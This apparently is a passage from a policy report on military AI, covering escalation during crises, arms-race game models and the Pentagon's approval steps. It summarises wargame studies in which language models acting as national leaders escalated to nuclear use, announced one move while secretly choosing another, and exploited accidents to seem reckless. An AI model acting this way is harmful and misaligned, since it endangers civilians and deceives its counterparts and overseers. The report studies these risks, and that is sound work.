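| Target recommendations | Month 0 | Month 12 | Month 15 | Month 15 | 3 months |
| Cyber agent working alone | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 24 | 6 months |

On these assumptions, faster alignment research would allow earlier adoption of the uses that need the most trust, but would not speed up adoption of the writing assistant. Companies may not do enough of this research on their own. CNAS notes that they would profit from better-aligned products, but that competition pushes them to put scarce staff and computing power into visible measures of performance. A force that did not wait for the evidence could have the cyber agent in month 12, a year earlier,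 but it would discover any misalignment during operations.

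## How faster decisions can raise the risk of escalation

A software fault that kills a few people can lead to many more deaths if a rival government mistakes it for the start of an attack. Escalation, an increase in the scale or violence of a conflict, is accidental when it results from something no leader ordered, such as a drone that fires because of a bug. It is inadvertent when leaders order an act without realising how the other side will see it. For example, a commander might bomb a radar to protect aircraft without knowing that the enemy also uses it to watch for a nuclear attack. It is deliberate when leaders knowingly escalate because they expect to gain from it or fear that waiting would be worse.

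An accident can also provoke deliberate escalation if the rival thinks it was intentional. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that no government will let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, but argues that arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed could make people more likely to choose war.

### From less time to a first strike

On 9 November 1979, computers at the US-Canadian air-defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training scenario into the live system. Staff checked satellites and radars and found within about six minutes that no missiles were coming. If staff had only had three minutes, leaders would have had to choose a response while the attack still looked real.

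Suppose leaders have T minutes to decide, and the evidence that disproves a false alarm arrives at a random moment, after C minutes on average. The chance that they still believe the alarm when time runs out is e^(−T/C).

| Minutes to decide (T) | Average minutes to disprove the alarm (C) | Chance that leaders still believe it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 14% |
| 6 | 6 | 37% |
| 3 | 6 | 61% |
| 6 | 3 | 14% |
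| 12 | 3 | 2% |

A rival that uses AI to find targets and plan strikes faster reduces T, the time available, while a government that uses AI to compare readings from its own sensors reduces C, the time needed for checking. Halving both leaves the risk at 14%, so faster decisions raise the risk only if T shrinks by a larger proportion than C. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis, which would increase C.

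Even if a government believes an alarm, it will go to war only if striking first looks better than waiting. Suppose it would lose 100 if it waited and the rival attacked, and nothing if no attack came. If it struck first, it would lose 80 in either case, because the rival would retaliate with its surviving weapons. Striking first then makes sense only if the government thinks an attack is more than 80% likely. If AI helps it find most of the rival's hidden missile launchers, it might lose only 50 to retaliation, and the threshold drops to 50%. The rival can do the same calculation, which gives it a reason to strike even sooner. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the same concern about non-nuclear weapons that could cripple a country's ability to retaliate.

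Automated systems that react to each other can leave people too little time to stop an escalation. Suppose each side answers the other's last move with one that is 10% stronger. After eight responses, the moves are more than twice as strong. If staff take six hours over each response, this takes two days, and leaders can telephone each other in the meantime. If software responds within a minute, it takes at most eight minutes. The faster responses are no stronger, but people have less time to interrupt them. If each response were instead 10% weaker than the last, the exchange would fade at any speed.

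In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) argues that AI has already brought the two countries close to war. To judge how much of the danger came from AI, outsiders would need to know what each government believed at the time and how long it had to decide.

### Simulated crises with language models

Armed forces use language models for analysis and planning, so researchers have tested what the models do in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model each govern a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day a copy could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade deals to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with no crisis, an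 invasion or a cyberattack.

GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.2% of their actions. Because the eight countries together took hundreds of actions in each game, GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per game even in the scenario with no initial crisis. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time, and its explanation in one case was "We have it! Let's use it."

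Those models are now several generations old. Rivera and colleagues also gave some countries conflicting goals, made every action take effect immediately and included no human decision-makers. They call their results a proof of concept, and the rates are weak evidence of how a government advised by a current model would act.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. Every turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

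At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In the only exception, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear threats and demonstrations. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated 25% of the time.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Games in which it at least threatened all-out nuclear attack | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
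|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne also gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of accidentally turning into a more severe one, and only the side responsible knew it was unintended. At 10% per action, a side that takes ten such actions has a 65% chance of at least one accident. Payne attributes two of the three cases of all-out war to this rule, although some of his footnotes describe them as GPT-5.2's own choices. Some models tried to exploit their accidents by letting the opponent think they were reckless.

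Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never beat another model, but with one it used them every time and won 75% of its games. A model that seems restrained in a test without time pressure may behave very differently in a crisis. However, Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns and not the time to think about each one, so they show the effect of running out of turns rather than of having to think quickly. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

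The 95% figure is a poor guide to real crises because the game's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. But a real leader who used nuclear weapons to gain territory might lose several cities to retaliation.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. They let AI players set their own goals and describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. Two nuclear states in a border dispute avoided war, and did so again after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told the state with the new weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms.

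League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and changed two features of Payne's design at once, so they cannot tell whether the models, the goals or the list of moves causes the escalation. They estimate that a few hundred runs with a single model could tell these explanations apart. The answer matters to armed forces because they would normally give a planning model a fixed objective, the condition that led to nuclear use.

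### Crisis games with people

Jacquelyn Schneider runs crisis games with human players at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. In the first large series, 580 people in teams of four to six handled a crisis in which cyberattacks threatened the systems that control nuclear weapons. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) found that fear about the vulnerability of these systems gave players no immediate incentive to strike first. In a Hoover Institution interview, Schneider said the danger came from misplaced confidence. If the same holds for AI, a leader who is sure that AI has found all the enemy's missiles is more dangerous than one who worries about what the enemy's AI can do.

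A later series, with about 300 players, was about AI in a crisis between the United States and China. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which 107 experts, in 21 teams, played advisers to the American president. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon near Taiwan. They then learned that the weapon had killed members of China's maritime militia, and had to plan what to do after China responded. Schneider reports that players generally distrusted the AI and wanted human oversight even if that made the weapon less effective.

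Lamparth and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate such teams. The models chose about half of the 21 possible actions as often as people did. When setting rules for the weapon, they escalated more often than people did, and GPT-3.5 more often let it fire automatically, but their choices after the deaths showed no clear pattern. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices, so a government could not rely on these models to predict how a particular foreign leader would react.

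Schneider describes tendencies rather than how often players escalated, so her results cannot be compared with Payne's 95%. Her players also knew that nobody would die and that they would not have to answer to voters. Even so, American players in her games, from students to senior officials, usually begin by gathering intelligence and playing for time. Some foreign groups start more aggressively, and South American officers were more willing than NATO players to attack nuclear forces early. Faster weapons would disrupt the habit of playing for time, which is possible only if a crisis lasts long enough.

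### How AI could give leaders more time

Some analysts expect AI to make crises safer. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that carefully controlled AI could help prevent nuclear conflict, and RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that refusing to use it for analysis would itself be a risk. Leaders could use AI to explore thousands of possible crises and see where escalation tends to get out of control. AI could also find evidence against a false alarm sooner.

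Suppose an attack is under way during one in 1,000 of a warning system's checks. The system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks. When it raises an alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 9%. If a second system with the same accuracy uses different sensors and also raises an alarm, the chance rises to about 91%. If the second system raises no alarm, leaders have good reason to wait. But if both systems read the same faulty data, the second alarm adds no information and the chance remains about 9%.

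Crisis games offer some support for this optimism. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games held in 2023 with 29 players who had at least ten years of national security experience. One group received an estimate of a rival's AI capabilities and the other did not. The two groups' first responses to the crisis did not differ significantly, and more than 60% of the players in each group combined different tools, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. CSIS concludes that AI is not inherently escalatory. The experiment does not support so broad a conclusion, because it varied what players knew about the rival's AI and not how quickly the AI acted. With so few players, it could also have missed a moderate effect.

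Better analysis helps only if leaders act on it. In 1964, senior American officials played a series of games called Sigma, in which the United States put pressure on North Vietnam in small steps. The games suggested that this strategy would work badly and that a war would be long and expensive. The officials had months to think about the results, but Schneider notes that they went on to support the same policies.

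Slowness can also be dangerous, because a rival may attack a country whose warning systems are visibly slow, expecting to achieve surprise. The rival is most tempted when the country is about to catch up, since it may think it will not get another chance. Payne's models produced this reasoning in every game about a change in the balance of power. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could also make nuclear threats more effective. An automated threat may be more believable because no leader can back down at the last moment, but this also means that no leader could stop it from being carried out after a false alarm.

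AI is most likely to calm a crisis when governments use it to check warnings against independent sensors, and when their own weapons can survive an attack. A country with missiles on hidden submarines, for example, can wait for better evidence because it will still be able to retaliate. AI is most likely to make a crisis worse when it helps find the other side's missiles, when the two sides' systems respond to each other directly, or when people cannot recall a weapon. In a 2026 paper, the American advocacy group ARI says the risk of unintended escalation is highest where communications fail, which is also where autonomy is most useful. It proposes giving operators at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence. That may be enough time for an operator to notice that the system has misidentified a target, but not to work out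 whether a war has begun.

### Why one state's caution is not enough

A force can prevent most of its own faulty strikes by checking targets better. It has much less control over escalation, because the other side's mistakes can also start a war. If each side in a crisis has a 2% chance of attacking because of a false alarm, the chance that at least one does so is almost 4%. If one side eliminates its false alarms, the other side's 2% risk remains, and a war would harm both populations.

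A state can also increase the risk without making any mistakes. Suppose country A eliminates its own false alarms but also fields AI that finds country B's missiles faster, cutting B's time to decide from 12 minutes to six. In the table of false alarms, halving the time this way raises the chance that leaders still believe a false alarm from 14% to 37%. If B's 2% risk rises in the same proportion, it becomes 5.4%. A would then be in more danger than when both countries had unreliable warning systems, which is an example of the security dilemma. Human control over nuclear weapons, which the American and Chinese governments have both endorsed, would not prevent this, because B's leaders would still make the decision themselves but would have half as much time.

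A can reduce the danger somewhat on its own by not attacking B's warning radars, keeping a telephone line open, and holding back weapons that threaten B's ability to retaliate. These steps give B more time and less reason to strike first. But A cannot test B's software or make B's officers wait for confirmation from a second sensor.

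## How competition between states weakens safety

Competition with a rival can lead a state to test its weapons less. A government that would normally test a new targeting system for six months may allow only two if it thinks a rival is about to field something similar. The rival may notice and shorten its own tests. Both states then have less reliable weapons, and neither has gained an advantage. Political scientists studied this problem long before anyone applied the idea to AI, and economists and philosophers have since modelled it as a race.

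### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that states have fewer ways than householders to protect themselves without alarming others. A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could threaten Germany's colonies and trade. AI creates similar problems. For example, software that finds flaws in a country's own networks so that staff can fix them can also find flaws in a rival's networks.

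Jervis uses two games to explain when states can escape the dilemma. In Rousseau's stag hunt, hunters eat well if they all help to trap a stag, but anyone who leaves to chase a rabbit ruins the hunt for the rest. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only out of fear that someone else will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. This table applies the two games to a state deciding whether to test its military AI properly.

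| Outcome for the state | Rank in a stag hunt | Rank in a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides test | Best | Second |
| It skips tests and its rival does not | Second | Best |
| Both sides skip tests | Third | Third |
| It tests and its rival does not | Worst | Worst |

The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in the order of the top two outcomes, but that order changes what would persuade a government to test. In a stag hunt, good evidence that the rival is testing is enough. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the same evidence makes skipping tests more tempting, so only a penalty or a change in the rewards would help. If the governments expect to face each other again indefinitely, a prisoner's dilemma becomes more like a stag hunt, because a government that skips tests now can lose the other's cooperation later.

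Jervis thinks that fear of the worst outcome in the table drives the dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive a rival's cheating can wait to see what the rival does. Americans argued about this when they considered a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while, and supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. Much of today's disagreement about military AI is likewise about how much harm a temporary lag would do.

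States can also enter a race because they fail to consider that all sides could hold back. In a 1903 memorandum, the British army considered whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. Jervis notes that it never considered what would happen if neither did. In ranking the two risks, Hegseth similarly compares moving quickly with moving too slowly, but not with a situation in which the United States and its rivals all take longer.

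### Reactions that settle down or run away

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, wrote the best-known equations for an arms race between the world wars. If x and y are the two sides' levels of arms, and x' and y' are the rates at which those levels change, then:

x' = ky − ax + g  and  y' = lx − by + h

The numbers k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure how much the cost of its own arms restrains it. Grievances or ambitions, g and h, would lead each side to arm even if the other had no weapons. Arms levels settle if ab is greater than kl, meaning restraint outweighs reaction. If kl is greater, each increase provokes a larger one and the levels rise without limit.

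The same equations can describe safety if x and y are the weeks of testing that each side skips. In a made-up example, a full test lasts 26 weeks, neither side skips any at the start, and g and h are both 1. If k and l are 1 and a and b are 2, then ab is 4 and kl is 1, and each side settles at skipping one week. If k and l are 2 and a and b are 1, then ab is 1 and kl is 4. Each side is then skipping 1.7 weeks after one year, 6.4 after two and 19 after three, and both stop testing altogether in the fourth year.

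One state can stop the runaway case alone. If it adopts strict testing rules that raise its own a from 1 to 5, ab becomes 5, which is greater than 4. It then ends up skipping three weeks of testing, while its rival skips seven. Stricter rules at home can therefore improve testing abroad, because the rival has less to react to. However, the state that adopts them has to accept that its rival will still test less and field systems about a month sooner.

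These values are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for military AI. Richardson also said that his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. Governments do sometimes stop to think, and in later models each side can work out what its rival will do.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the standard race model for AI. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

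A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 it does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers the rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

In the version of the model with public information, every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, write out the payoffs, and the result follows quickly from them. If the runner-up accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI is safe with probability s. To win, it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and it then gets about s − Δ. It prefers to do this whenever:

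s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it sets its safety level, s, to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), or to 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The runner-up has no reason to overtake at that point, because its expected payoff is 0.2 whether it overtakes or stays behind. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

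Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when teams know only their own capability, and when they know no team's capability, not even their own. This table uses their formulas and assumes that going from the lowest possible capability to the highest gives a team the same advantage as going from complete safety to no precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
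|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team without this information would have to give up a lot of safety for a small increase in its chance of winning, while a team that sees a close rival knows that a small cut could decide the race. More competitors usually increase the risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than safety cuts. If it matters five times as much, and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

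The result about information is a poor guide for governments. Teams in the model that cannot see their rivals still know the range of possible capabilities, whereas American analysts in the 1950s believed the Soviet Union had a missile force that did not exist. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, and lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of their model.

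### What a lead can buy

The formula s = Δ/e supports part of the case for speed. A leader that doubles its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 can double its safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and still win, which cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. In this model, a state that is level with its rival can't be careful without risking defeat.

A lead makes people safer only if the leader uses it to improve safety. If the leader keeps its safety at 0.4 after doubling its lead, the chance of disaster is still 60%, and the leader only wins by a wider margin. In practice, a force that is three months ahead could spend two of those months on testing and still field its system first. Hegseth's 30-day target for new models doesn't change with the size of the US lead, so under that rule a larger lead allows no extra time for testing.

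The lead in the formula is also a lead in capability. A force that gets ahead by skipping tests has no such lead, because it falls back as soon as it resumes testing. Better data, more trained staff and faster contracting would give it an advantage it could later trade for safety.

Halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. The runner-up's enmity is what matters, since the runner-up decides whether the race is worth a gamble. A leader that promises to dominate its rivals therefore makes its own position more dangerous by giving them more reason to gamble.

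Sharing the prize has the same effect as lowering enmity between competitors. Bova and colleagues study a rule under which companies promise in advance to give part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and every competitor values those causes as much as its own profits, an enmity of 0.5 has the same effect as one of 0.25. With a lead of 0.2, safety then rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The effect is smaller if competitors value the causes less. States would find this harder than companies. A country can share medicines or profits with a rival, but if it gives away half of a military advantage, it no longer has the advantage it wanted. The winner might also be too powerful for anyone to hold it to its promise.

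### How much racing speeds things up

The newest models of competition deal with superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks) or AI that comes close to it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, economist Li Gan (2026) estimates how much competition shortens the last stage of development, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Gan models three companies in one country rather than rival states. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable.

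| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the stage | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and used them as inputs to the model, which produced the 69 months and the 6%. The model therefore estimates how much companies would slow down if a common rule removed the reward for arriving first, but does not predict how fast they will race.

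The key assumption is that arriving earlier makes a company more likely to win a large commercial prize, while a catastrophe would hurt all three companies. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, a total that grows while the companies develop and use their models. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers that total by about 0.083. Under a shared rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. About 0.075 of the 0.083 comes from the racing company's fear of losing the prize.

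The result holds only if delay is useful. In the model, every extra month adds to what researchers know about safety, and that knowledge protects all later systems. If delay didn't add to this knowledge, a slower pace would only expose the world to dangerous systems for longer, and companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Racing would also end if every company published all its findings immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. Gan notes that foreign rivals could read the findings too, which is a serious drawback for a government that wants to keep a military lead.

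Restraint by one competitor helps, but not much. If one company slows to the coordinated pace, the other two cut their spending on capability only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what a common rule would achieve. Requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% would lower the risk to 54%, but the companies would also race harder and lose some of the benefit. Audits that leave companies free to choose their speed, such as those in September's White House accord, would not slow the race in this model.

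### Whether rivals could agree to stop

Some advocates of a race argue that the United States must be the first to build superintelligence because the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts that superintelligence would give this advantage but argues against a race. If superintelligence could defeat any army, a nuclear-armed rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished, or to steal its results. If AI improved fast enough to outpace every rival, its developers would have little time to learn how to control it. The few people in charge of the superintelligence would also have power over their own country as well as its enemies. The paper concludes that both states would prefer mutual restraint, so they face a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma.

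In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. This threshold is very sensitive to the payoffs, however. If the payoff were 9 for racing alone and −20 for holding back alone, the state would need to be more than 95% sure. The game would still be a stag hunt, but hardly any government is that sure its rival will hold back.

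An example in Katzke and Futerman's own paper shows how restraint can fail. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes that China is 20% likely to build it if the United States does not, and that this would be as bad as losing control, so the United States builds it. Evidence that reduced its estimate for China from 20% to 5% would reverse the decision. The argument would also change if AI improved gradually because, as Katzke and Futerman recognise, rivals could then keep up, no state would gain a decisive advantage, and the motive for the race would largely disappear.

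Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be, relative to the value of a safe win, for two states to stop racing. Each state either races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. The table gives the thresholds that the paper's formulas produce for two equally capable states. The winner's advantage is 1 if the loser gets nothing. When uncertainty is higher, speed and capability have less effect on who wins.

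| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Both states race if the cost is below | Each state pauses whatever its rival does if the cost is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in a stag hunt, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. If losing control could mean human extinction, its cost could easily exceed 1.6 times the value of winning. But the thresholds apply to the cost leaders perceive, and a leader who considers the danger science fiction may put that cost close to zero.

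In this model, a lead can make a joint pause harder to achieve. A state with a moderate lead (0.1 in the model's units) is willing to join a pause once the cost exceeds 0.4, but its rival is willing only above 2.8. The weaker state would probably lose a careful contest, so it has more to gain from a reckless one. Armstrong and colleagues found that a lead increases safety, partly because teams in their model can choose any level of precaution. Roussel and colleagues allow only two levels and have the states choose only once, though they recognise that a contest with several moves might turn out differently.

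The finance scholar David Tan (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, the size of a possible disaster does not deter any state from deploying. Suppose a system is worth 60 if it works, costs 10 to deploy, and has a 50% chance of causing a disaster that means a loss of 100 for every state. A state that deploys first can expect to lose 30. If its rival deploys first, it can expect to lose 50, because it is exposed to the disaster with no chance of the benefit, so it deploys. If the loss from the disaster were 200 instead, the expected losses would be 80 and 100, and deploying would still be better by 20.

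The possible disaster does not affect the choice between deploying and waiting because Tan assumes that the rival will deploy if the state waits, and that the rival's system is just as dangerous. If the rival would also wait, the state would not deploy, because it could avoid any loss by waiting. Mutual nuclear deterrence works for this reason, since a state that does not attack can expect to survive. A state that believes its own system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to deploy first. If it puts its own chance of success at 60% and its rival's at 50%, it would deploy even a system worth almost nothing, and a worse possible disaster would make it more eager to do so. Danzig's warning that other states may have lower safety standards could therefore be used to justify haste as well as caution.

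Tan identifies two ways to restore caution. One is to penalise only whoever deploys an unsafe system, ideally by twice the harm the disaster would do to each state. The other is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize, about 45% in this example. He accepts that nobody could post collateral for the ruin of the world, but a smaller penalty would still make states wait for a more valuable system before deploying.

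Tan disagrees with Roussel's group mainly about what a rival does when a state waits. Current evidence does not settle this, but it gives some reason to doubt Tan's assumption that a rival is already racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, a US crash program could provoke China into racing.

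### How far the models apply to defence

In most of these models, the competition ends when someone wins a single prize. But armed forces adopt AI in many uses over many years, and a force that fields a drone-guidance system second can still be first with the next version. Jervis's point about repeated games is therefore important. Suppose two rivals each get 3 points in a round when both test properly and 1 when both skip tests. If only one skips tests, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If each side responds to such cheating by skipping tests from then on, the cheater gains 1 point now but loses 2 in every later round. Testing is then the better choice if the chance that the rivalry continues after each round is more than about 33%.

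The rivals also need to notice cheating. If noticing takes two rounds, the rivalry must be at least 58% likely to continue after each round, and if it takes five, at least 80% likely. Outsiders can rarely see whether a foreign army has tested its targeting software, so repetition may do less to protect testing than to protect limits on things that satellites can count.

If losing one round does little harm, as in the earlier Lanchester example with gradual progress, a force can also wait to see whether its rival is skipping tests before it responds. If progress is very fast, or if war is likely within weeks, waiting is more dangerous and the single-prize models become more relevant. These models also fit AI that could find a rival's hidden nuclear missiles, since one success might be enough to remove the rival's ability to retaliate.

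Another difference is who suffers when a weakly checked system fails. In Tan's model the harm falls equally on everyone, but military accidents vary.

| Who suffers | Example | Effect on the state's own incentive to test |
|---|---|---|
| The force itself and its allies | Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet in 2003 | Strong, because the force pays for its own mistakes |
| Foreign civilians | The strike on the school in Minab | Weak, unless courts, allies or voters impose a cost |
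| Both rivals | A false alarm starts a war | Moderate, because tests at home remove only one side's false alarms |

A state that shoots down its own aircraft bears the loss itself, much as the deployer bears Tan's penalty, so competition should weaken tests against friendly fire less than tests that protect foreign civilians. Even the risk of war still gives a state some reason to test, because better tests of its own systems reduce that risk.

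Gan's model of competing companies may fit one part of defence better than models of competing states do. A company that insists on limits can lose business to one that does not, even if no foreign rival is close, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. However, competitors do not always give up safety for speed. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results, although its rivals were releasing new models every few weeks. That is one company and a short delay, but a model in which competitors always make that trade would not have predicted it.

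### Whether "arms race" is the right term

Paul Scharre of CNAS argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI is not an arms race. Scholars usually use the term for rivals that increase their weapons or military spending unusually fast in response to each other, and AI accounted for only a very small share of defence budgets. Scharre also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or computer networks than like missiles, which a country can count and try to outbuild.

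Scharre still thought the competition was dangerous. He feared that officials who believed they were in a race would cut testing short and field unsafe systems. He also feared that each side's efforts to react faster would speed up war until people could no longer control it, even if neither side wanted that. His argument is therefore compatible with the security dilemma and with much of what the race models predict. The point about budgets could become outdated as spending grows, but the one about general-purpose technology is more durable, at least for systems short of superintelligence.

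Rendall and colleagues use the term "arms race" for something that could still be prevented. They warn that racing to superintelligence could leave the United States behind a rival, start a war or end human control over AI. They also describe how the narrative that the race has already begun has become established in the United States. President Trump, for example, has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

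If the United States and China are in an arms race, k and l in Richardson's equations should be well above zero, so that each side's spending or test waivers rise after the other's. PLA Daily has used the Iran war to urge Chinese forces to speed up, which is a small piece of evidence for this. But both countries also have their own reasons to adopt AI, such as lower costs and pressure from industry, and would probably adopt much of it without a rival.

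The choice of words can affect the outcome, because in a stag hunt each side acts on what it expects the other to do. In the version where a state holds back only if it is more than 95% sure that its rival will too, a government that was 97% sure would hold back. If talk of a race lowered its estimate to 90%, it would race, and its rival would then have good reason to race too. But a government that held back because it wrongly believed there was no race would get the worst payoff in the game.

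## What oversight consists of and how much time it takes

A government that believes it is in a race will look for checks to cut. The time this saves depends on how much of the wait comes from checks rather than from paperwork, budgets and queues. The Pentagon publishes few figures on this. One of the few known waits lasted 18 months, and it was for vetting a company rather than testing its model.

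### From public release to regular use

When a company releases a new model and an army brigade wants to plan operations with it, several offices have to act, often one after another, before the brigade can use the model regularly.

| Step | What it can catch | Known times | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A supplier's power to cut off access, unclear prices | Three months of talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon, without agreement | Administration and bargaining |
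| Company clearance | Foreign influence, poor protection of secrets | 18 months for Anthropic | Checking, plus an unknown amount of waiting |
| Security authorisation | Ways to break in or leak data | ChatGPT arrived about eight weeks later than OpenAI expected | Both |
| Data access | Missing or outdated records | Rarely published | Mostly administration |
| Test and evaluation | Unreliability, weakness to deception, misalignment | Rarely published | Checking |
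| Legal and policy review | Unlawful uses, weapons that need senior approval | Rarely published | Checking, and waiting for signatures |
| Training | Users who trust the model too much or too little | Rarely published | Preparation |
| Monitoring | Faults that appear only in use | Starts after fielding | None before use |

The 18-month figure comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. It covers the vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance, which a company needs before it can support classified projects. The vetting takes about 18 times as long as Hegseth's 30-day limit, but a company does not have to repeat the whole process for each new model. The 30-day limit is therefore realistic only for suppliers that the Pentagon has already cleared, which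 favours them over newcomers.

Security authorisation covers the computing service that runs the model. In June 2025 the government authorised Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified work, but secret networks need a separate approval. Officials can grant that approval quickly when they want to. On 1 May 2026, nine weeks after the administration banned Anthropic, the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Some of the seven new suppliers had probably begun the process before the ban, so approval may take longer than nine weeks.

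Connecting the model to military data requires negotiating with the owner of each set of records and then converting the formats. Most of this work is administrative. It improves safety only if someone also checks that the records are correct, and an office in a hurry can connect a database without that check.

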